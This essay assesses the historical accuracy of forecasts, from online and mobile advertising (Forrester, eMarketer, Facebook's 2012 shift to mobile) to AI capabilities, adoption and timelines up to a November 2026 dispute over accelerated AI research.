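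These are good reasons to distrust precise numbers, but not to avoid numbers altogether. Dan Gardner and Tetlock argued in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the two sides should agree on fair tests of their claims. Rough probabilities can also support good decisions. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that in Tetlock's long-range study, acting whenever specialists gave a country at least a 30% chance of declaring nuclear weapons within five years would have caught 82% of the cases, with false alarms for only 4% of the others.

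### Scenarios and robust choices

Suppose a newspaper in 2009 is deciding what to build for phones. These are its invented profits, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Symbian still leads in 2012 | A newer system leads |
|---|---|---|
| Symbian app | 10 | −2 |
| iPhone and Android apps | −2 | 10 |
| Website that works on any phone | 5 | 5 |

The website is the robust choice, and a newspaper that could not survive a $2 million loss should build it whatever the probabilities. A richer newspaper that wants the highest average profit should build the website only if it thinks Symbian has between about a 42% and a 58% chance of leading. Kay and King are right that the managers don't need an exact probability, but managers who can afford the loss still need to know whether the chance is above 58%.

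Managers usually look for robust choices through scenario planning, in which they test their plans against several possible futures. Its most famous success is at Shell, whose planners had described a sharp rise in oil prices before one happened in 1973. But Shell is a single example, and firms have less reason to publicise scenarios that didn't help.

Experiments on scenario planning give mixed results. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after writing scenarios, which is an improvement if their ranges had been too narrow, as most people's are. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that scenario planning made students less likely to change their decision when the same facts were worded differently. Neither experiment could show whether scenario planning would help a company earn more over the following decade.

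Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In work Tetlock published in 2005, experts considered detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, and many then gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Vivid details made each story seem more likely, and the most open-minded experts were the most affected. A planning team can catch this mistake by writing down a probability for each scenario, including "none of these", and checking that they add up to 100%.

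## How well was the growth of online and mobile advertising forecast?

Digital advertising is a good market for testing old forecasts because one industry survey has measured it since 1996. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, pays the accountancy firm PwC to collect revenue figures from American companies that sell advertising online. IAB (2005) gives annual totals for the early years, and IAB (2016) extends them to 2015. PwC estimates the revenue of companies that don't take part and doesn't audit the figures the others submit. Parker (2000), in *IAB*, noted that sceptics distrusted the figures because ad sellers gain when their industry seems to be growing. But ten companies earned about 70% of the revenue in most years, and the largest of them published their own accounts, so the totals are unlikely to be far wrong.

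The table compares the survey with forecasts from four research firms (Forrester, Jupiter Communications, eMarketer and BIA/Kelsey) and a bank, Credit Suisse. The ratio is again the actual figure divided by the forecast. All figures are for the United States except those in the first row.

| Forecast | Made in | Amount forecast | Outturn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, online worldwide, 2004 | 1999 | $33 billion | About $14 billion | 0.4 |
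| Forrester, online, 2004 | 1999 | $22 billion | $9.6 billion | 0.44 |
| Jupiter, online, 2003 | 1999 | $11.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 0.63 |
| Jupiter, online, 2005 | 2000 | $16.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 0.76 |
| eMarketer, online, 2009 | 2005 | $22.3 billion | $22.7 billion | 1.02 |
| Forrester, online, 2010 | 2005 | $26 billion | $26.0 billion | 1.00 |
| eMarketer, online, 2011 | About 2007 | $42 billion | $31.7 billion | 0.75 |
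| eMarketer, mobile, 2011 | About 2007 | $4.8 billion | $1.6 billion | 0.33 |
| eMarketer, mobile, 2014 | 2010 | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 5.0 |
| BIA/Kelsey, mobile, 2014 | 2010 | $2.9 billion | $12.5 billion | 4.3 |
| Credit Suisse, mobile, 2014 | About 2010 | $6.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 1.9 |
| eMarketer, mobile, 2015 | 2011 | $4.4 billion | $20.7 billion | 4.7 |

Forecasts of total online advertising were off by at most a factor of about two and a half. Forecasts of mobile advertising were at first three times the actual figure and later about a fifth of it.

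### Forecasts from the dot-com boom

In 1999 Forrester interviewed 50 marketers, added data on company revenues and internet use, and built a model of the next five years. Forrester's *Online Advertising To Reach $33 Billion Worldwide By 2004* forecast that American spending would grow by 51% a year. That probably seemed restrained, since the IAB's measure of American online advertising revenue grew by 141% in 1999. But many of the biggest advertisers were internet start-ups that soon ran out of money. Revenue peaked at $8.1 billion in 2000, fell to $6.0 billion in 2002 and had only just passed its old peak by 2004. Over the five years it grew by about 16% a year.

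Forrester and the IAB defined online advertising slightly differently. Forrester excluded barter, revenue-sharing and advertising that internet companies bought from each other. It estimated American spending in 1999 at $2.8 billion, while the IAB estimated $4.6 billion. Barter can explain little of the gap, because Parker reports that barter, trade and packaged deals made up only 5% of transactions late that year. Forrester may also have been slow to recognize how fast the market was growing. InternetNews' *Study* reported that 1999 was on course to far exceed analysts' expectations. If definitions explained the whole gap and it stayed proportionally the same, actual spending in the forecast year would be about $5.8 billion by Forrester's definition, and its ratio to the forecast would be 0.27 instead of 0.44.

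The best source for actual worldwide spending is ZenithOptimedia, a group of agencies that buy advertising space. It put the internet's share of world advertising in 2004 at 3.6%, according to Lesprom Network's *ZenithOptimedia forecasts 5.4% adspend growth in 2005* (2005). RBR's *ZenithOptimedia sees Internet overtaking outdoor, radio* gives the world total as $385 billion, so internet advertising came to about $14 billion. Roughly 30% of that was spent outside the United States, close to the third that Forrester had expected.

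Forrester also predicted that 53% of American online ad spending in 2004 would be performance-based, meaning that advertisers pay for clicks or sales rather than for the number of times people see an ad. The share was 8% at the end of 1999. It reached 41% in 2004 and passed 53% between 2007, when it was 51%, and 2008, when it was 57%. Total revenue passed $22 billion in the same interval. Forrester's forecast for 2004 therefore described the market fairly well, but about four years early. The window that Mullins used would allow a five-year forecast an error of only a year and a half.

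Jupiter's first forecast was almost certainly for the United States, although Cox (1999), in *Online Ad Spending Predicted to Reach $11.5B by 2003*, does not mention a country. Jupiter said the total would equal about three-quarters of current radio spending, and American radio stations were selling about $15 billion of advertising a year at the time. The missing country matters because worldwide spending in 2003 was also roughly $11.5 billion on ZenithOptimedia's figures, so a scorer who assumed that Jupiter meant the world would call the forecast nearly perfect.

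The same report contains a better forecast. Jupiter expected online classified advertising to bring in only $1.4 billion by 2003, because free and cheap listings would keep prices down even as use grew. The actual figure was $1.2 billion.

Jupiter published its second forecast after internet shares had begun to fall. ClickZ's *Online Ad Spending to Increase to $16.5 Billion by 2005* lists the formats included in the total as banners, email, viral campaigns, affiliate networks and sponsorships, but not search advertising. Search accounted for 40% of all online advertising revenue in 2004. If it had the same share in 2005, all other formats brought in about $7.5 billion, less than half of Jupiter's forecast. The ratio of actual revenue to the forecast, 0.76, looks respectable only because search revenue made up much of the shortfall.

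### The accurate forecasts of 2005

The two best results in the table were both partly luck. MediaPost's *Full Year Interactive Ad Revenues Up 33% 2004* gives eMarketer's forecast year by year. The forecast was slightly too high for 2005, too low for 2006 and even further below actual revenue for 2007, when revenue was 1.19 times the forecast. The recession then cut revenue by 3% in 2009, and the ratio fell to 1.02. eMarketer had underestimated the growth and had not foreseen the recession, and by the final year the two errors nearly cancelled out.

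Forrester's forecast of $26 billion for 2010 seems to match the outcome exactly, but its analysts were now counting "online advertising and marketing", a broader category than the IAB's. Forrester expected $14.7 billion in 2005, a 23% increase, which implies about $12.0 billion in 2004, about 24% more than the IAB's figure of $9.6 billion. If Forrester's category was still 24% larger in 2010, the comparable total was about $32 billion and the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.2, which is still a good result for five years ahead. The Forrester analyst Charlene Li presented both this forecast and the one from 1999.

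ZenithOptimedia was even more cautious. In April 2005 it expected the internet's share of world advertising to reach 4.4% in 2007, but a year later it estimated that the share had already been 4.5% in 2005. Between those dates it admitted, "We have tended to underestimate Internet advertising," according to MediaPost's *TV Ad Spending 'Peaks,' Looks Peakish Relative To Online*. So forecasters were too optimistic at the end of a boom and somewhat too pessimistic a few years after the crash. We would expect this if they gave recent experience too much weight, but a handful of forecasts can't establish a general rule.

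Forrester also published part of the breakdown of its total. IAB's *Internet Ad Revenues Hit $31 Billion in 2011* (2012) lists 2010 revenue by format.

| Format | Forrester's forecast for 2010 | Outturn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | $11.6 billion | $11.7 billion | 1.01 |
| Display (banners and sponsorships) | $8 billion | $6.7 billion | 0.84 |
| Everything else | $6.4 billion | $7.7 billion | 1.2 |

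The search forecast was excellent, though the same doubt about definitions applies as for the total. The accuracy of the display forecast depends on what Forrester counted as display. Forrester said that the category "includes" banners and sponsorships. If it also includes animated advertisements and video, the actual figure was $9.6 billion and the forecast was too low.

The last row is what remains after subtracting search and display from the total. Forrester forecast classifieds and email separately, but its announcement has no figures for video, which earned $1.4 billion in 2010, or for mobile, which earned $0.6 billion. Mobile appears only in a survey of 99 marketers, 52% of whom were interested in advertising on phones and pocket organisers, compared with 64% for blogs and 57% for RSS, a way of subscribing to updates from websites. Social networks do not appear. The IAB first measured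 them separately in 2012, when they earned $2.9 billion, and by 2015 they earned $10.9 billion.

Leaving out mobile barely affected a forecast for 2010, but by 2015 it would have made the whole breakdown of revenue by format hard to interpret. IAB (2012) explains that PwC had previously spread mobile revenue among the older formats and was now reporting it separately. This change lowered search's share of 2010 revenue from 46% to 45%. In 2015, search's share was 34% if searches on phones counted as mobile, and 49% if they counted as search.

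### Coupons and text messages

Three of four early forecasts of worldwide mobile advertising spending in 2011 were much too high. In January 2007 eMarketer expected $13.9 billion. The Media Leader's *US Mobile Marketing To Grow In 2007* cites forecasts of $11.3 billion from Informa and $2.9 billion from JupiterResearch, and Fierce Network's *Exponential growth seen for mobile advertising* reports that ABI Research expected $19 billion. The actual total was about $5 billion, so only JupiterResearch's forecast was too low.

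These firms were forecasting a different business from the one that emerged. ABI expected almost half of its $19 billion to come from television broadcast to phones, a service that hardly anybody used. eMarketer's total included text-message promotions and free calls for people who listened to advertisements. MarketingCharts reports that eMarketer later forecast that text messages would bring in 74% of the money in 2012. One of the successes of the time was a Dunkin' Donuts campaign that sent coupons for a new latte to people's phones. According to MediaPost's *High Conversions Fuel Mobile Ad Growth*, 4% of recipients responded and visits to the shops rose by 21%.

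Phone operators controlled the mobile advertising market. An advertiser could not buy space across several networks at once, and eMarketer warned that anyone who tried would have to "go through some grief" to learn about handsets. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hard cell* (2008) describes how operators guarded their subscriber data. Sprint, for example, took an advertiser's material and chose the recipients itself. Many in the industry expected operators to share this data within a year or two. The smartphone made their cooperation much less important, because Google and Facebook could learn a good deal about phone users without it.

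The same newspaper article reports eMarketer's forecast that American mobile advertising would reach $4.8 billion in 2011, three times the actual figure. Some of that error probably comes from a change of definition. eMarketer put American spending at about $900 million in 2007, but its later figures imply only about $415 million in 2009. Even in a recession, the market is unlikely to have halved while phone use was growing, so the firm had probably narrowed what it counted or corrected its earlier estimates.

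### Growth of 35% a year, or 110%

By September 2010, eMarketer had cut its forecast of mobile ad spending in 2011 from $4.8 billion to $1.1 billion. HispanicAd's *Mobile Ad Spending up nearly 80% in 2010* (2010) reports that eMarketer expected $743 million in 2010 and just over $2.5 billion in 2014. A year later eMarketer was more optimistic, forecasting $4.4 billion for 2015, according to HispanicAd's *Smartphones, Mobile Internet set stage for increased Mobile Ad Spend* (2011).

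Differences in definition explain little of the forecast error this time. Both eMarketer and the IAB counted display, search, video and text-message advertising, on tablets as well as phones, and their figures for 2010 were close, at $743 million and $641 million. If anything, comparing the forecast with the IAB's later figures understates the error. eMarketer's own count for 2014, which Pew Research Center reproduces, was $19 billion, more than seven times what it had predicted.

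The error was in the growth rate. The forecast rise from $743 million to $2.5 billion in four years implied growth of about 35% a year, but over the same period the IAB's figures grew by 110% a year and eMarketer's own by about 125%. The 2011 forecast implied growth of 37% a year up to 2015, but the actual rate was 90%.

The same errors look smaller when measured in time. Mobile revenue was $1.6 billion in 2011 and $3.4 billion in 2012, so it passed $2.5 billion about two years earlier than eMarketer had forecast. In a market that doubles every year, a forecast that is off by two years is wrong by a factor of four. An advertiser deciding when to hire a mobile team could have tolerated that error, but a company deciding how much to pay for a mobile advertising business could not.

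Other forecasters did not do much better. BIA/Kelsey forecast $2.9 billion for 2014, according to Eddy (2010) in *Mobile Advertising to Reach $2.9 Billion in 2014*. Credit Suisse's forecast of more than $6.5 billion, which PocketGamer.biz reported as the high end of the range, was still too low by almost half. Even estimates for the then-current year, 2010, varied by a factor of 25, from $242 million to $6.1 billion, according to HispanicAd's *Industry Trends spur big Mobile Ad Spending*.

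eMarketer's forecast was too low mainly because it underestimated how much advertisers would pay to reach each phone user. Unexpected growth in smartphone sales explains less of the error, since Gartner's forecasts of sales in these years were too low by a factor of only about 1.3. eMarketer relied partly on other research firms' estimates, data from existing mobile advertising networks and marketers' plans, none of which covered companies that were not yet selling mobile advertising. Text messages were still the largest mobile advertising format in 2010 and 2011. eMarketer had also only recently learned that its previous forecast was far too high.

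Forecasts changed slowly in response to new evidence. In the autumn of 2011, eMarketer described its new forecast as "sharply higher", but Insurance-Canada.ca's *eMarketer* (2011) shows that it raised the figures for each year by between 11% and 33%. Even a 33% increase would have raised the 2014 figure to only about $3.3 billion, closing less than a tenth of the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

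Forecasts were still too low in 2014. In January of that year, Gartner (2014) forecast worldwide mobile advertising revenue of $18.0 billion for the year, and said growth would slow because the supply of advertising space was rising faster than demand. *Global Mobile Advertising Revenue 2014* (Knapp, 2015) put actual revenue at €24 billion, or about $32 billion, but its figure for 2013 was also higher than Gartner's. Gartner expected growth of 37% and Knapp measured 65%, so starting from the same 2013 level, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.2.

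### Facebook in 2012

Facebook applied to sell shares to the public on 1 February 2012. Its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012) reported 845 million monthly users, of whom more than 425 million had used Facebook on a phone or tablet in December. Facebook showed no advertisements on those devices. The company said it did not "directly generate any meaningful revenue" from mobile users and warned that revenue might suffer if people used phones instead of computers, as quoted in MarTech's *Why Necessity Will Soon Make Facebook The World's Largest Mobile Ad Network* (2012). Facebook's *Amendment No. 4 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012) gives 488 million mobile users out of 901 million by March.

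American companies selling shares have to list whatever might go wrong, so Facebook's warning was not a forecast. The figure of 425 million mobile users also made the danger look larger than it was. *Facebook files a big IPO* points out that many of these people also used Facebook on a computer, where they still saw advertisements, and that the company did not disclose how many used only a phone.

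On a computer, most of Facebook's advertisements sat in a column to the right of the page, but a phone screen had no room for one. Facebook therefore put advertisements in the news feed, the stream of friends' posts that people scroll through. It began with "sponsored stories". If somebody clicked to say that they liked a coffee chain, the chain could pay to show this in their friends' feeds. Ordinary advertisements followed. An advertisement in the feed takes up as much of a phone screen as a friend's post, so people notice it more than a small box at the edge of a page.

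In the autumn of 2012 Facebook added advertisements for installing apps. Tapping one opens the app's page in the app store, and the developer can later check how much the new customers spend. A games company that earns an average of $3 from each new player has good reason to keep buying installations until the price reaches $3. These advertisers depended on app stores, and Apple had opened the first big one only four years earlier. None of the formats in eMarketer's 2010 and 2011 forecasts (messaging, banners, search and video) describes what these advertisers were buying.

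The next table uses the advertising revenue and mobile shares in Facebook's annual reports. The last two columns follow from them.

| Year | Advertising revenue | Mobile share | Mobile | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $4.3 billion | 11% | $0.5 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 2013 | $7.0 billion | 45% | $3.1 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 2014 | $11.5 billion | 65% | $7.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
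| 2015 | $17.1 billion | 77% | $13.2 billion | $3.9 billion |

Revenue from computers barely changed, so nearly all of the growth came from phones. By 2018, mobile's share of revenue was above 90%. A little under half of Facebook's 2014 revenue came from the United States and Canada, so the company probably earned more from American phone users that year than eMarketer had forecast for the entire American market.

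Forecasters reacted quickly once they saw results. Facebook earned about $150 million from mobile advertising in the third quarter of 2012. eMarketer then raised its estimate of that year's growth in American mobile advertising from 80% to 180%, with the year almost over, according to AdExchanger's *eMarketer Raises Mobile Ad Forecast, Citing Facebook's Rising Fortunes*. But Facebook accounted for only 8.8% of the new $4.1 billion total. Google's market share implies that its mobile revenue rose from about $0.9 billion to $2.3 billion that year, so ordinary search advertising on phones contributed far more to the surprise in 2012 than Facebook did.

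Some people saw the opportunity from the start. Greg Sterling argued in MarTech on the day of the filing that Facebook would have to put advertisements on phones and that its mobile pages could be worth about $2.5 billion a year. Facebook passed that figure in 2013. Sterling's headline went too far, because Google remained the larger seller of mobile advertising, but he was right to doubt that a Facebook phone would succeed, as one went on sale in 2013 and failed. Rebecca Lieb of the research firm Altimeter told VentureBeat that Facebook would "play heavily" in mobile.

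Investors were less sure about mobile advertising. Facebook went public at $38 a share in May 2012, and by September its shares were trading below $18. They did not get back to $38 until August 2013, after the company had reported that mobile made up 41% of its advertising revenue. Investors also worried that early shareholders were becoming free to sell.

Sterling and Lieb had an easier job than the people who made forecasts in 2010. The audience already existed, and Facebook had published its size. They also didn't have to imagine a new product, because Facebook had mentioned sponsored stories in the mobile feed as a possible source of revenue in the filing. It was still uncertain whether users would put up with advertisements among their friends' posts, and how much advertisers would pay for them.

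### The total kept to its trend

American online advertising revenue rose by $33.5 billion between 2010 and 2015, and mobile supplied 60% of the increase. We can test whether a forecast that ignored phones would still have predicted total revenue by projecting the growth rate up to 2010 forward to 2019 and comparing the result with the $124.6 billion reported by IAB (2020).

| Years used to measure the trend | Growth per year | Forecast for 2019 | Ratio |
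|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | 18% | $116 billion | 1.1 |
| 2005–2010 | 16% | $97 billion | 1.3 |
| 2000–2010 | 12% | $75 billion | 1.7 |

The first row is not a fair measure of a forecaster's likely accuracy, because nobody in 2011 could have known which starting year would work best. But even the worst of the three forecasts was closer at nine years ahead than eMarketer's mobile forecasts were at four. None of the three required knowing about app stores or sponsored stories.

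One likely reason is that advertisers move money between formats more readily than they change how much they spend. When people searched on a phone instead of a computer, the advertiser often paid the same company for much the same thing. Online advertising also grew by taking money from other media. American newspapers sold about $46 billion of advertising in 2004 and about $21 billion in 2011, although the two figures come from different sources. In 1999, Forrester had named newspapers among the media with the most to lose. This kind of growth is limited by how much advertising other media still have to lose.

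## How well have forecasters anticipated the progress and adoption of AI?

AI is a fairer test of forecasting than the smartphone was, because many of the forecasts included dates or probabilities. So far, most specialists have underestimated AI's abilities or expected them to arrive later than they did. Forecasts of its use and effects have a more mixed record, and the most important ones can't be checked for years.

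### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to estimate threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions about AI.

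| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes all depended on the same fast improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a 1 in 500 chance that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about 1 in 32,000.

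The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology.

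Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. Many of the questions suited these simple rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

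The tournament also tested whether discussion would bring participants' views closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts were more worried than superforecasters about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so the results so far can't show which group is right about it.

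### Surveys of AI researchers

Several large surveys have asked AI researchers when machines will outperform people at every task. The table shows the year by which their combined answers imply a 50% chance of this.

| Survey taken in | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date hardly moved for six years, then shifted by 13 years in a single year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Different people answered each time, and the 2019 question allowed machines to fall short on a few tasks, but neither seems likely to explain the sudden change. The 2019 researchers also went back to some of the people surveyed in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that this group's date moved later, from 2062 to 2076, while its dates for several nearer milestones moved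 earlier. The group was small, and the change in its long-range date could easily be due to chance.

Forecasts of AI progress depend more on the wording of the question than on the year of the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the date when AI would outperform humans in every task, but 2116 as the date when it would be able to automate every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that most respondents had not worked out a forecast, and that we shouldn't rely much on either date.

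Their forecasts of specific abilities are more useful. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026. Language models could do this by about 2023, three years early, which is at the edge of the window Mullins allowed for a ten-year forecast. The 2023 respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, and would download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can do both in 2026, which doesn't count against the forecast because it covered any time up to 2028.

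### Forecasts made a year ahead

Forecasters predicted AI's abilities in 2025 much better when they made their forecasts shortly beforehand. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was about right on most of the benchmarks related to AI research. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in the surveys did.

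Forecasts can be too bullish. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this figure to 75%, which means a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months.

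In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when training a transformative AI system would become affordable. We can trace the error in that estimate to one number, the rate at which better algorithms would make training more efficient. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But Cotra expected an efficiency gain of about 30% a year, relying mainly on one study of image recognition, and the retrospective gives the actual figure as 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

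AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin indistinguishable from chance, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Tournaments like this one need questions that resolve quickly, so the result doesn't show whether AI can forecast a platform shift ten years ahead.

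### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions about AI roughly every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. The panel answered in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

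A 60% chance by the end of 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant. The experts probably expected the chance to rise over time, so their forecast for the first year or two may have been lower.

LEAP's forecasts can be misread without the exact wording of the questions. For one question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average expert predicted 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

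### A scenario for 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Kokotajlo wrote it as one plausible path and expected reality to diverge from it quickly. The dates for most of its main claims have now passed.

| Claim, with its year in the story | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
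| **Capability** | | |
| The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations (2024) | The largest known runs were about that size | Right |
| Developers improve models by letting them work longer before answering (2025) | This became standard from late 2024 | Right |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts (2025) | Meta's Cicero reached a high human standard in 2022 | Three years late |
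| AI assistants do useful paid work (2026) | They do, above all in software | Right |
| Developers train these assistants largely on games (2025–2026) | They used coding, mathematics and web research | Wrong |
| **Adoption** | | |
| Revenue covers training costs within about a year (2023) | OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year, and training cost $100 million or more | Right |
| Chatbots run short of new users (2024) | Use kept growing quickly | Wrong |
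| Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots regularly (2026) | More than a billion people use AI | Too low |
| **Effects** | | |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | The shortage got worse | Wrong |
| AI has not sped up world economic growth (2026) | It has not | Right |
| The internet splits into political territories, each with its own AI censorship and propaganda (2026) | It did not | Wrong |

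This is a very good record for five years in a fast-moving field. The claims about capability were the most accurate, while the story's most dramatic social prediction failed. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) also found the technical claims more accurate than those about society. Its author graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 in roughly an hour. The yearly results add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

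The one clear success on effects was also one of the safest predictions, since few new technologies speed up world growth within five years. Graders also don't always agree. The 2025 evaluation counted "We don't see anything substantially bigger" among the most impressive predictions for 2024. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, lists the same claim among the misses because some larger models came out that year. The story also refers to "Harris' election" in 2024. Kamala Harris ran that year and lost, so a scorer has to decide whether the phrase meant that she would win.

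Kokotajlo told Collier that the propaganda prediction had basically failed, though the size of the real effect is hard to know. One explanation they discussed is that technology companies stopped trying so openly to steer political debate, a change in business and politics that forecasters could not have predicted from trends in computing. Kokotajlo also admitted to not having worked out the costs and revenue of chatbots that play video games. Processing a game's images is expensive, and the ability to play would bring in little extra revenue.

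People are reading a 2021 scenario in 2026 because it turned out well, so we should be careful about how much this record proves. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of Kokotajlo's later co-authors, says "He got it all right" and then lists several misses. A fair comparison would need every detailed AI scenario from 2021, including the forgotten ones. Kokotajlo invited critics to produce a more accurate one, but a large enough collection of scenarios will contain a good match by luck, as old science fiction does. The reasoning behind the story is better evidence of skill. Kokotajlo worked out what developers could do next with a model that predicts text, and most of those steps followed in roughly the right order.

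### Users, revenue and productivity

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay predicting human-level AI by 2027. It also forecast that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* calls this the clearest miss, because the best figure by late March 2026 was $60 billion. The forecast was off by less than a factor of two, with three months left. If revenue was growing by 150% a year, it would reach $100 billion about seven months after March, a few months later than forecast.

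Another scorecard, the partly AI-written *Situational Awareness* (2026), names a different prediction as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner expected freely available models to fade as the leading companies pulled ahead, but in 2026 the best of these models are only months behind. His prediction was about market structure, which phone forecasters also found hardest to predict.

AI companies can also misjudge their own growth. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

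AI has spread faster than most earlier technologies, but the figures are hard to compare. A summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) says that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the PC or the internet. That can't be a share of the world's population, because the same summary ranks the United States 24th among countries, at 28.3%. The 53% presumably comes from a different survey or a smaller group of countries. Anyone scoring an old adoption forecast would first need to choose which measure to use.

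It is too early to score the best-known forecasts of AI's effect on jobs and productivity. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, and that it exposed the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American GDP by only about 1% over ten years. Even the larger estimate, spread evenly, is about 0.7% a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in growth. The jobs figure can't be scored at all, because "exposed" jobs may or may not disappear.

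GDP may also miss part of the benefit. The AI Index summary puts the value of generative AI to American consumers at $172 billion a year by early 2026, or just over half a percent of GDP. Much of this is probably the value of free or cheap services beyond what people pay for them, which GDP does not count.

### The disagreement in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its AI forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the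 most bullish of the group, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven factor of 1.7, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which the same calculation converts into an AI-driven factor of about 1.2 to 2.4.

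The group's own model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November 2026 at less than 4%. The model may have been wrong, METR's estimate may be too high, or both. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its range of settings but used only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. They considered several reasons why the model had been wrong, without reaching strong conclusions. Several extrapolations in their article point to 2027 or 2028, but these rely on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other prominent people who shortened their forecasts after the same report, so their revisions aren't independent confirmation.

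Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but disputes the conclusions the AI Futures Project drew from them. Faster AI research is evidence that companies are automating AI research, but it doesn't show that an automated researcher could quickly produce a system that beats experts in every other field, because that might require data that is slow to collect.

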